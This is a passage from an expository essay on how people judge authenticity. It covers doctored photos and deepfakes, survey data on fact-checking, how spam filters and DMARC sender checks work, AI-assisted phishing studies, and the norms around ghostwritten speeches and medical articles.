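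A doctored picture can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash asked 203 British adults about the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Some first saw a genuine photograph, and others saw a version with riot police and protest placards added. Some of the altered copies carried a prominent note that they had been Photoshopped. With or without the note, people who saw the altered version gave different estimates of how many spectators were protesters than people who saw the genuine one. In two further experiments, on the 2011 royal wedding, a crude forgery in which a police motorcycle was missing its front wheel had about as much effect as a convincing one.

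The effects were small. In the torch relay experiment, only three of the nine questions showed any, and people answered straight after seeing the picture, so the effects may not have lasted. Nash's explanation is that a picture makes an event familiar and easy to imagine, whether or not people find the picture credible. If that is right, a fake may still influence viewers who recognise it, and regularly checking images would not prevent all of the harm.

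### How many people look things up

In 2021, 47% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 said they had seen something online in the previous three months that they thought untrue or doubtful, and 23% said they had checked some of it, according to Eurostat's *How many people verified online information in 2021*. By 2025 the share who had checked was 29%, ranging from 64% in Ireland to 10% in Greece, according to Eurostat figures that the Greek newspaper To Vima reported.

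These percentages are shares of the whole population, so they can rise because more people have doubts or because more doubters check. Both happened in Ireland. The Central Statistics Office's *Information Integrity* reports that 80% of internet users had doubted something they saw online in 2025, up from 63% in 2023, and that 76% of the 2025 doubters had checked. The Independent put the share of doubters who checked at 64% in 2021. In the Netherlands, 63% of people had doubts in 2021 and 72% did in 2025, according to Statistics Netherlands' *7 in 10 people sometimes doubt the truth of information seen online*. Of the 2025 doubters, 68% said they check.

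People who check mostly search online. Among the Dutch who check, 84% look for more information online, 54% check the source, and about a third talk it over with someone offline. In a Eurobarometer survey of social media users, also from 2025, almost half said that when they are unsure about a post they typically compare it with other sources, and about 40% said they check whether the source is reliable, according to data.europa.eu's *Spotting disinformation*. Another 29% read the comments, which is risky because hostile comments can make a true post less believable too. Only 14% use fact-checking tools, according to the Lisbon Council's account of the same survey. Neither the Irish nor the Dutch office gives a separate figure for reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture and is the most direct check on an old photograph with a false caption.

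Young people check most. In Ireland, 95% of people aged 16 to 29 who had doubts checked. Google, which has an interest in the answer, reports in *Survey shows how people decide what to trust online* that members of Gen Z are twice as likely as people aged 68 or older to verify something with a search engine. Older people are also less likely to have doubts. In the Netherlands, 48% of people aged 65 and over had doubted something online, compared with 84% of those aged 25 to 44.

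When asked why they didn't check, 65% of Dutch non-checkers and 86% of Irish ones said they already knew that the information or its source was unreliable. About 20% of the Dutch non-checkers said they did not know how to check, and just under 10% found it too difficult. Skipping the check makes sense for someone who is sure, since it wouldn't change their mind, but the detection experiments suggest that people are sure too often. A viewer who dismisses a third of genuine pictures on sight and never looks any of them up loses a lot of true information without noticing.

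These survey results don't quite show that people check habitually. Someone who searched once in three months counts as having checked. The questions also cover only content that people already suspected, which leaves out fakes good enough to raise no suspicion. Surveys of this kind can't measure whether the checks worked.

### When doubt spreads to genuine material

Teaching people about fakes can make them doubt real pictures as well, a worry researchers had long before deepfakes. In *The credibility of news photography in the digital age*, Vernon (1997) showed some people published examples of digital manipulation, some a videotaped demonstration of the techniques, and some both. The groups hardly differed afterwards. All the groups agreed that news photographs were losing credibility, so perhaps the demonstrations had little left to add. In *Acquiring Knowledge of Digital Video Manipulation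 Techniques*, Stavchansky (2007) taught people how video editors recolour a necktie, alter a skyline or change the words on a poster. People who had the lesson then rated television news as less credible than people who had not.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, ran a larger test with about 2,000 people in Britain. Some watched a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump before the video reveals the trick. Others saw only a short clip without the reveal. The clips did not persuade significantly more people that Obama had said it, but they left more people unsure, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. A deepfake that fails to deceive people can therefore still lower their trust in news, though news on social media probably deserved some of the suspicion.

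Efforts to help people recognise misinformation can also make them doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe both false and true claims.

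Whether that trade is worth making depends on how common false items are. Suppose a warning leads people to reject 10 more of every 100 false items and 4 more of every 100 true ones. In a feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them false, people would reject 5 more false items and 38 more true ones. The warning would do more good than harm only if believing a false item were more than 7.6 times as harmful as doubting a true one. If half the items were false, the warning would do more good than harm even if doubting a true item were twice as harmful as believing a false one.

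There is some evidence that people can expect fakes without doubting everything. In Nightingale's first experiment, people who believed that more than 70% of the photographs they saw in daily life were digitally altered caught slightly more of the altered ones, and did not wrongly reject more of the originals. The result surprised the researchers, who wanted it replicated before anyone relied on it.

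General polls can't isolate this kind of spillover, just as they couldn't isolate the effect of digital editing. The share of Americans with a lot of trust in federal government information about elections and politics fell from 22% to 13% between 2024 and 2026, but AI images spread widely and the president changed in the same period.

### Whether crying fake works

Someone caught on tape has a reason to want the public to doubt recordings. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) measured how much politicians gain from such doubt. In five survey experiments, they showed over 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians. Some responses called the story false and said nobody could know what to believe any more, while others blamed it on opponents and called on supporters to rally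 behind the politician.

Both responses won back support from people of either party when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They were largely ineffective when the scandal was shown on video. The false denials did not lower people's general trust in the media.

Viewers in the surveys by Schiff and colleagues evidently still thought they could learn something from how a video looked, as Rini would expect. But the surveys predate tools like Sora 2 and Veo 3. Viewers who judge clips from those tools correctly 62.5% of the time have less reason to treat video as conclusive, and a politician has more reason to claim that a real video is fake. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the reassuring result about video is the one most likely to be out of date.

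### Whether people are giving up

In 2018 the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned of "reality apathy", in which people facing constant misinformation stop trying to tell true from false. The idea is close to authenticity indifference, but it covers people's effort as well as their behaviour. If reality apathy had set in, fewer people would check what they see, and participants in experiments would not bother to look closely.

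Checking has become more common across the EU since 2021, although more slowly than doubt has spread in some countries. Participants in Nightingale's experiments typically spent 24 to 30 seconds on each photograph, without pay, and did better than chance. The experiments can't rule out apathy at home, because they told people that some of the pictures were fake and gave them nothing else to do.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 American adults, conducted between 29 July and 10 August 2026, in which only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Only 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. About 37% found it difficult to know whether information about candidates in the midterm elections was true. People who find checking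 difficult might well stop trying, but the poll did not ask whether they had. Someone who refuses to rely on a chatbot's answer may also still care whether it is true. The question about verification covered AI-generated information in general, including text, so it is only weak evidence about pictures.

Xue's results also fit poorly with the idea that people do not care whether a clip is real. If they did not care, their certainty about it should have had little to do with whether they would share it, but the overconfident were the most willing to share. This suggests that at least some people share fakes because they are wrongly sure of their own judgment.

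Greece is the most plausible case of apathy about checking. The share of people there who had checked something doubtful fell from 19% in 2023 to 10% in 2025, while the share in Ireland rose to its highest level yet. Greeks may have stopped bothering to check. But the figure counts only people who doubted something and then checked it, so it may also have fallen because AI pictures were becoming harder to spot and fewer Greeks noticed anything to doubt.

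## How filters and sender checks took over the fight against email spam

Anyone can email a million strangers for almost nothing, and for most of email's history senders could put any address in the From line. By 2003 some officials feared that spam would drive the public away from email. Orson Swindle, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that June that spam was "about to kill the 'killer app' of the Internet". Fallows (2003) estimated in *Spam* that almost half of the 30 billion or more emails sent each day were junk. AOL, one of the two biggest internet providers she described, reported blocking about 67 spam messages per inbox per day.

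People kept using email, and the Pew Research Center, which published Fallows's report, tracked how Americans felt about it. Pew asked about 1,400 internet users nearly the same questions in each of four telephone surveys. Researchers have no comparable record for doctored photographs. The later figures come from two more Pew reports, *Email users get more spam* (2005) and *Spam 2007* (2007).

| Share of email users who said spam had... | June 2003 | February 2004 | January 2005 | Early 2007 |
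|---|---|---|---|---|
| made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| made them use email less | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| made being online unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |

### Trust stayed low while use recovered

All three measures peaked in February 2004, a month after a federal anti-spam law took effect, and were lower a year later. Loss of trust returned only to its 2003 level. In samples of this size, a difference of less than about four points could be chance, so 52%, 53% and 55% are effectively the same. The share who had cut back on email kept falling. People giving up email doesn't explain that decline, because 91% of internet users had email in both 2003 and 2007. The last figure in the bottom row is less certain, since the 2007 survey asked about "using email" and the earlier ones asked about "being online".

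The flat trust figures do not necessarily show lasting damage, because the question was whether spam had made people less trusting, and someone could truthfully say yes years after getting over it. Some of the distrust was sensible, since anyone could forge a From line. In a 2007 Pew Research Center survey, 35% of people who said spam was no problem for them still trusted email less because of it. Among the 18% who called it a big problem, 82% trusted email less and 37% used it less.

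Fallows wondered at the time whether people were "becoming resigned to it, just like air pollution", according to InternetNews' *Americans Learning to Live With Spam Agita*. Resignation would be a form of authenticity indifference, but it can't explain why people noticed so little of the growth in spam. The filtering company MessageLabs measured spam at 40% of all email in 2003 and 73% in 2004. Yet in January 2005 only 28% of people with personal accounts told Pew Research Center that they were getting more spam than a year earlier, and 22% said they were getting less.

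Pew suggested that either better filters or more careful users might be keeping the extra spam out of inboxes. Users' habits changed little between 2003 and 2005. The share who avoided posting their address on websites fell from 69% to 64%, and the share who had chosen an unusual, hard-to-guess address rose from 14% to 19%. About 6% had bought something from an unsolicited email, much as before. By 2007, 71% of users relied on filters from their email provider or employer, up from 65% two years earlier.

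People became somewhat more careful. The share who had ever clicked a link in spam fell from 33% in 2003 to 23% in 2007. Fewer people also received pornographic spam, the kind they hated most (52% of users in 2007, down from 71% in 2004). Filters therefore don't fully explain why people were less bothered by spam, but they are the most likely reason that few noticed its share of email had nearly doubled.

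### How a filter decides

Early filters mostly relied on hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent six months writing such rules before he gave up on them. Blocking every message that contained the word "click" caught almost 80% of his spam but also blocked 1.2% of his genuine mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more genuine messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a statistical filter that did better. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) had already tested a similar one.

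A filter of this kind starts with two collections of old mail, one of spam and one of genuine messages. Graham used about 4,000 of each. It counts how often each word appears in each collection, which gives a ratio for every word: how many times likelier the word is in spam than in genuine mail. When a new message arrives, the filter applies Bayes' rule in the form

odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × ...

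Suppose 70% of incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The message contains "refinance", which appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, a ratio of 40. It also contains "Thursday", which appears in 2% of spam and 10% of genuine mail, a ratio of one fifth. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives 2.33 × 40 ÷ 5, or about 18.7 to 1, which is a 95% chance of spam.

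Whether 95% is enough to block the message depends on how much worse it is to lose a genuine email than to receive a junk one. If it is G times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed G to 1. Graham thought it was about ten times as bad for most people, and he blocked anything above 90%, or 9 to 1. Sahami and colleagues blocked only above 99.9%, or 999 to 1. Graham's filter would therefore block the refinancing message, and theirs would deliver it.

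In practice the odds are rarely so close. Graham's filter combined the fifteen most telling words in each message, and few messages scored near the middle of the range. The percentages are too extreme because multiplying the ratios treats every word as separate evidence. Words such as "free" and "offer" often appear together, so the filter partly counts the same clue twice. Sahami and colleagues admitted that their probabilities were not very accurate, but judged that the 99.9% cut-off still worked.

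In their test on 251 messages, a filter that looked only at words missed about 6% of the junk and wrongly blocked nearly 7% of the genuine mail. After they added about 35 telltale phrases and about 20 other clues, such as the hour of sending and whether the sender had a university address, the filter missed under 2% of the junk and blocked no genuine mail. The test was small, but it shows the advantage a filter has over a person who goes by the sender's name, because forging dozens of weak cues at once is much harder than forging one strong one.

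New tricks can even help the filter. A misspelling invented to dodge it soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because genuine mail almost never contains it. A word's position also matters. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham reported that "free" indicated spam with 98% probability in a subject line, compared with 65% in the body. A filter trained on one person's mail can also use information that spammers lack. Graham wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, so the word worked almost as a password to his inbox.

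To get past such a filter, spam has to resemble the recipient's ordinary mail, which leaves little room for a sales pitch. Graham estimated that spam drew at most 15 responses per million messages and made money only because sending it cost almost nothing. Newsrooms deterred fakes by punishing the people who made them. Spammers were hard to punish because they forged their identities and moved across borders, but filters could reduce their earnings.

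### Genuine mail in the spam folder

Recipients notice when a filter lets spam through, but not when it blocks a genuine message, because they don't know the message exists and the sender assumes it arrived. In 2003, 30% of email users told Fallows that they were concerned about filters blocking mail sent to them, and 23% about filters blocking mail they had sent. Yet in 2007 only 51% checked their spam folder at least once in a while, and 46% almost never did.

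Graham predicted that wrongly blocked mail would become more dangerous as filters improved, because people would stop looking at what the filter caught. The rule for when checking is worthwhile leads to the same conclusion. If it takes two seconds to glance at each message in the spam folder and one in 100 is genuine, finding a genuine message takes 200 seconds, which costs about 80 cents at Herley's $14.50 an hour. If one in 1,000 is genuine, it takes 33 minutes and costs about $8. A better filter wrongly blocks fewer messages, but people are less likely to find each one, and most would be right not to look.

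### How one server checks another

A filter judges what a message looks like, which does not stop a sender from forging the From line. Three technical standards now let the receiving server check the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) explains how they work together.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. The owner publishes the list in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, and a receiving server checks whether a message came from one of those servers. The domain it checks is the one in a return address that servers exchange between themselves and readers don't normally see.

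With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system cryptographically signs a message in the name of a domain, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published. Some AI agents now sign their web requests in a similar way.

Neither check protects the From line by itself. A criminal can register a domain, list his own server and sign his own mail, then put a bank's address in the From line. Both checks would pass, because they test the criminal's domain. DMARC closes this gap by requiring that the domain in the From line match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank can also publish a request that receivers take no particular action on messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

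All of this happens before the message reaches an inbox, so an email user can benefit from DMARC without having heard of it. Browser padlocks, by contrast, relied on the public noticing and understanding a symbol.

A pass proves only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. Herr and Levine stress that it doesn't make a message safe or desirable. A pass also doesn't identify the person who wrote the message, so mail from a hijacked employee account passes. DMARC ignores the display name, which many mail programs show in place of the address, and look-alike domains that swap a letter l for the digit 1. A fraudster who registers one of these domains can pass every test. A pass does give a domain a stable identity, so a mail provider can track its behaviour and treat its messages accordingly.

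The checks also reject legitimate mail. A mailing list's server often changes messages before passing them on, which breaks the original signature and makes them fail the checks. If the writer's domain has asked receivers to reject failures, subscribers may never see the message, and the list's software may even cancel their subscriptions because their addresses seem dead. Herr and Levine tell receivers not to reject mail solely because a domain asks them to, but concede that few follow the advice. Many lists now avoid the problem by replacing the author's address in the From line with their own.

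### Gmail and Yahoo make the checks compulsory

For years, each domain owner could choose whether to set up sender checks. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) summarises earlier scans that found SPF records on between 37% and 54% of the million most popular sites, and its own study examined how badly many owners had configured those records. Owners had little incentive to do this work, because a company may need months to find all the systems that send mail in its name, while the people who benefit are mostly strangers who would otherwise receive forged messages.

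The big mailbox providers could change this because almost every company wants to reach their users. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on all incoming mail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. He also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Yahoo backed and which took effect in February 2024.

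Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must now use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep spam complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* advises keeping the complaint rate below 0.1% and never letting it reach 0.3%. A sender who reaches the 5,000-message threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Since November 2025 Google has enforced the rules more strictly, temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks them.

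The complaint limit gives ordinary users a tiny part in the checking. Pressing the spam button takes a second, and the provider combines everyone's reports to decide how to treat the sender. A company that annoys too many people loses access to its audience, a penalty like those that newsrooms could impose on photographers but nobody could impose on the White House.

According to Fleck's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*, Microsoft announced plans for its own requirements soon after Google and Yahoo did. Smaller senders were less likely to know about the Gmail and Yahoo rules. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 37% of senders of all sizes had not heard of them.

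Google shared its first results in October 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* (2024) reports them as a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer, and a 50% rise in bulk senders following good security practice. The first two figures imply that about 408 billion such messages arrived in the earlier period. AutoSPF describes the drop as a comparison of 2024 with 2023, although 2024 had more than two months left when Google shared the results. Valimail and AutoSPF both sell authentication services, so they have an interest in promoting these figures.

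Unauthenticated mail can also fall without a drop in fraud, because a spammer who sets up DMARC on his own domain can have his mail counted as authenticated. Google hasn't shown how much of the fall in unauthenticated mail came from honest companies fixing their systems, how much from spammers giving up and how much from spammers adapting.

The rules also left many organisations open to forgery, since Google accepts a DMARC record whose policy is to take no action on messages that fail the check. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026. It found that 29% had no DMARC record and another 31% had a no-action policy, so 60% had done nothing to stop others from using their domain. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faults in the email authentication of 766 (84%) of 915 organisations that Chile classes as vitally important, though these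 faults ranged from minor errors to gaps that allow forgery. DMARC became an internet standards-track specification only in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

### What still gets through

Kumaran says Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and block nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If so, up to 15 million a day may still reach inboxes, and these probably include the messages that most resemble genuine mail.

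In Pew's surveys, phishing held steady while pornographic spam fell quickly. The share of users who had received an unsolicited request for financial information was 35% in 2005 and 36% in 2007. Graham's argument that filters would keep spammers from making their sales pitch doesn't apply to phishing messages, which have no pitch. They copy a bank's security notice or a colleague's request, so they use the same words as ordinary mail.

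AI makes that copying easier. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports an estimate by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda that AI had written 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to divert a payment. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that the researchers trained software to recognise AI-written text and could test it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The sample included only emails that Barracuda had already identified as unwanted, so the estimate leaves out the messages its filters missed, which matter most to recipients.

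So far attackers seem to use AI mainly to correct their writing. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Wang that they were fixing typos and grammar but had kept their old tactics. Clumsy English was one of the few signs of fraud that ordinary readers could spot, so losing it weakens readers' judgment more than it weakens filters, which can also look at where a message came from.

Personalised phishing emails are more worrying than well-written ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. The software searched the web for each person's email address, built a profile from the results and wrote an email based on it. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or an AI had written them. The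 AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0%, and emails that a person had researched and written by hand got clicks from 24.2%.

The human writers were still more persuasive, but the AI messages cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. If a person spent ten minutes on each message, each click would cost about $10 at Herley's hourly rate. Ordinary people used to be protected from tailored fraud because it took too much labour to target them, and that protection is now weak. However, the study measured clicks, not stolen passwords, and it can't show how many of these messages a commercial filter would have stopped.

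Criminals had been slow to take up the method. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used AI models to score 6,000 phishing emails reported to an industry database since September 2023. Targeted messages in the sample scored only 8.6% on personalisation, compared with 75% to 92% for messages the researchers generated from social media profiles. Since the sample goes back to 2023, it may understate what attackers do now.

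Phoning the payee before a large transfer still works against these messages, because the call doesn't depend on how convincing the email was. Filters make this habit more practical by leaving people far fewer suspicious messages to consider.

### Unanswered phone calls

Telephone calls had the same flaw as email, since callers could make almost any number appear on the screen, but the public reacted differently. In a July 2020 survey of 10,211 American adults, eight in ten said they didn't generally answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called, and 19% said they generally did (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 2020). YouGov found similar reluctance in a survey of 17 markets. In most of them, fewer than one in ten people said they always answered such calls. In the United States, 13% said they often answered them.

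Pew didn't establish why people had stopped answering. Robocalls, call-blocking apps and screening during the working day are all plausible reasons, and 91% of respondents thought people at least sometimes pretend to be someone else to steal personal information. Genuine callers suffered, including some health officials who struggled at the time to get through to people exposed to Covid-19.

Most people hadn't given up on the telephone entirely. When an unknown number called, 67% of Americans let it ring and then checked for a voicemail, while 14% ignored the voicemail as well. Letting a call go to voicemail is an easy way to check a caller, because the recipient can judge the message at leisure and many automated callers won't leave one.

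Telephone companies adopted a counterpart to DKIM, a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs the call and states whether it knows that the customer is entitled to use the number, knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, or knows only where the call entered its network. The company at the other end verifies the signature and can use it to block or label the call. American regulators required large carriers to adopt the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so a call that passes through it may arrive unsigned.

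Pew's survey came almost a year before that deadline, so it can't show whether signed calls persuaded anyone to pick up again. There is reason to doubt that they would, since a signature can prove that an unfamiliar number is genuine but can't make it familiar. Email providers can also use a message's contents and the sender's past behaviour, along with a verified domain, to sort it before the recipient looks, while a phone company has to decide whether to let a call ring before the caller has spoken.

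## Where audiences expect, accept or reject ghostwriting

The name on a speech or memoir often shows only who approved the text, much as a sender check can show that a bank authorised an email but not who at the bank wrote it. Politicians have used ghostwriters for so long that few people consider it fraud. When drug companies did something similar in medical journals, it became a scandal. The reactions differed because audiences expected different things and used the names for different purposes.

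### How presidents came to use other people's words

Alexander Hamilton and others helped George Washington write his Farewell Address. Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, dates the first White House speechwriting job to the 1920s, when Judson Welliver began writing for Warren Harding. Radio stations were just starting up, and presidents needed material for a new audience. In 1969 Richard Nixon set up a separate writing office, which moved speechwriters further from the advisers who made policy.

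Calvin Coolidge evidently thought he could deliver borrowed words in a speech but not publish them as his own, an early version of the norm on ghostwriting. American Heritage's *Ghosts In The White House*, written while Dwight Eisenhower was president, says that Coolidge had agreed to dedicate a concert hall, knew nothing about music, and got a member of the Boston Symphony Orchestra to help with the speech. When an editor later collected his speeches, Coolidge asked him to leave that one out because "it isn't mine".

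Franklin Roosevelt's speeches often went through twelve or thirteen drafts by several writers. Samuel Rosenman, the chief writer, insisted that the speeches were always Roosevelt's, because the president did the final polishing and they expressed his convictions. The writers dreaded his improvised additions and jokingly formed a "Society for Prevention of Ad-Libbing". Roosevelt knew that the additions made a speech sound like his own, so he must have thought listeners still cared whether it did.

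By the 1950s, ghostwriting was no secret. A newspaper columnist named five men as the main architects of Eisenhower's 1956 campaign speeches, and the American Heritage article describes listeners muttering, "I wonder who concocted that one." These listeners knew about ghostwriting, but they were cynical about it rather than approving.

Political memoirs followed the same pattern. Hillary Clinton reportedly used three ghostwriters for *Living History* (2003), for which her publisher had agreed to pay a reported $8 million. Readers buy such a book for the politician's own account, and a ghostwriter can supply the prose without changing whose account it is. But the person named on the cover also gets credit for writing well. Christianity Today's *Ghostwriting* describes a celebrity called Charlie whose publisher wants only his name on the cover because it will sell more books. Readers praise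 Charlie for his clear writing, and he accepts compliments that belong partly to someone else.

### Whether a ghostwritten speech deceives

In 1961 the American scholar Ernest Bormann made the best-known case against ghostwriting, calling it a deception akin to plagiarism. He argued that audiences judge a speaker's character and mind by the speech, so a speaker who uses someone else's words also gets the reputation those words create. In his view, a ghostwritten speech is not reliable evidence of the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement".

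Bormann's critics usually reply that leaders are too busy to write, that a speechwriter is a specialist like any other, and that audiences know leaders have help. One American speechwriter told Świątczak-Wasilewska that you should hire a writer for a speech just as you would hire a surgeon to remove your gall bladder. The comparison misses his point that people judge a speaker's thinking by the speech, whereas they don't judge a patient's character by the surgeon's work.

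The claim that audiences already know is stronger, but speechwriters don't behave as if they fully believe it. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the speechwriting scholar Jerry Tarver's observation that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker ended by thanking the writer. If listeners knew and did not mind, the thanks would do no harm. They probably know in general that politicians have writers but don't think about it while listening.

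A better defence is that the principal, the person the ghostwriter works for, supplies the ideas, approves the text and answers for it afterwards. A speech prepared this way may be poor evidence of the speaker's eloquence, but it is still good evidence of their commitments, which are mostly what voters need to know. Bormann's objection is stronger when the audience is judging ability, as with a student's essay or an application letter.

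Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed twenty speechwriters, twelve of whom worked for governments. Most rejected Bormann's charge, and one who wrote for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". Speechwriters can be expected to defend their profession, but some also objected to working without enough contact with the speaker, or to speakers who deliver text written by lobbyists or sponsors. A Canadian government speechwriter complained that the approval process often edits out whatever made a speech sound like the person giving it. A speaker in a large office may therefore approve every word of a speech but contribute few of its ideas.

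### What blog readers expected and what they approved of

People disagreed about whether ghostwriting was acceptable on company blogs, which were supposed to offer personal contact. Defenders said that blogs were no different from speeches. Critics said that readers came to a chief executive's blog to hear from the chief executive, and one asked, "When did outsourcing your relationships become okay?"

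Gallicano and colleagues surveyed 1,518 Americans, including about 500 readers of each of three kinds of blog: company, politicians' and nonprofit. They asked about the usual ghostwriting arrangement, in which the named author provides the ideas and gives final approval. The table shows the share of readers who thought each practice was common, then the share who found it acceptable. The last column comes from an earlier survey of 291 public relations practitioners, who answered about executives.

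| Practice, without disclosure | Company blogs: common / acceptable | Politicians' blogs: common / acceptable | Nonprofit blogs: common / acceptable | Practitioners who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the posts | 57% / 40% | 52% / 34% | 34% / 36% | 71% |
| Replying to comments on the author's own blog | 64% / 40% | 65% / 37% | 53% / 36% | 56% |
| Commenting on other people's blogs | 52% / 33% | 51% / 28% | 44% / 31% | 43% |

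Expecting ghostwriting did little to make readers accept it. Readers were far more likely to expect it on a company's blog than on a nonprofit's (57% against 34%), but acceptance was only four points higher for companies. These are group averages, so they can't show whether the readers who expected ghostwriting were also the ones who approved of it. Still, if expecting it made readers accept it, the gap in acceptance should have been much larger.

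Among readers of politicians' blogs, about 45% rejected ghostwritten posts and 34% accepted them. Gallicano and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ghostwritten posts by companies and politicians passed the qualified expectation of reality test, because most readers expected them and fewer than 20% did not. Posts by nonprofit leaders failed. The margin is thin for politicians, since another 28% of their readers were neutral about whether the practice was common. Almost half of this audience therefore did not clearly expect ghostwriting, which weakens the conclusion if the theory is meant to protect reasonable readers.

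The researchers still advised executives and politicians to disclose their ghostwriters, because so many readers disapproved. Some practitioners feared that disclosure would make a blog less engaging, but the researchers replied that anyone who stays silent for that reason is relying on readers to believe something false. An earlier study of chief executives' blogs found a statement about help from writers or editors on five blogs and none on forty others, though some of the forty may have had nothing to disclose.

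The survey had a 14% response rate and only one question on each practice, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between readers and practitioners is too large to dismiss for those reasons. But everyone in the survey read a blog of the relevant kind at least once a month, including the many who thought such blogs were commonly ghostwritten and disapproved. Their reading habits showed less demand for authenticity than their answers did.

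### Why medical journals demanded disclosure

In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The lawsuits that followed gave researchers access to internal company documents. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) examined about 250 of them.

"Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib" found that Merck employees had prepared reports of clinical trials, sometimes with medical publishing companies, and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. Merck's marketing staff also planned review articles, which summarise the research on a treatment for doctors, and hired companies to write them. The recruited academic was often the only named author and was offered a fee. Of 24 published trial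 reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Of 72 reviews, only 36 disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the company had paid the author.

*The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes a similar arrangement, based on about 1,500 documents from lawsuits over hormone therapy for menopause. Wyeth, the manufacturer, paid a communications company called DesignWrite to produce articles that academics then signed. The articles played down the risk of breast cancer and promoted unproven benefits, including protection against dementia.

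These academics had approved the text, just as a president approves a speech, but approval was not enough because doctors relied on the byline as a sign of independence. Voters can hold a president to a promise in a speech, whoever wrote it. A professor's signature on a drug review is valuable because the professor is not the company that sells the drug, and a hidden company author removes that independence. The order of work mattered too. A speechwriter is supposed to start from the speaker's ideas, but Merck and Wyeth started from the company's message and then looked for someone to sign it. Świątczak-Wasilewska's speechwriters objected to text from lobbyists for much the same reason.

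Patients were also unable to protect themselves from ghostwritten journal articles. A voter who distrusts a speech can discount it, but a patient seldom reads the article behind a prescription. The patient relies on a doctor who relies on the journal, so a false byline can harm someone who never saw it.

The journals responded with the kind of rule that newsrooms had applied to photographs. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the most widely used standard, which Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) summarise in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* Authors must contribute substantially to the work, draft it or revise it critically, approve the final version and be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. The ICMJE also tells them to acknowledge people who helped with the writing and to disclose who paid for it. The authorship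 requirements resemble the speechwriters' own terms, but Tarver thought this kind of disclosure would spoil a speech.

Compliance with authorship rules has been partial. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) estimated, from a survey of corresponding authors, that 7.9% of articles published in six leading journals in 2008 had a ghost author, meaning an unnamed person who had done enough to deserve credit. That was down from 11.5% in a 1996 survey. About 17.6% had an honorary author, a named person who had not done enough, hardly different from 19.3% in 1996. The true figures may be higher, because authors were reporting their own breaches. Editors can see who signed a paper but usually can't see who drafted it, so authorship rules are much harder to enforce than a ban on moving pixels in photos.

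### Whether the hand or the decision counts

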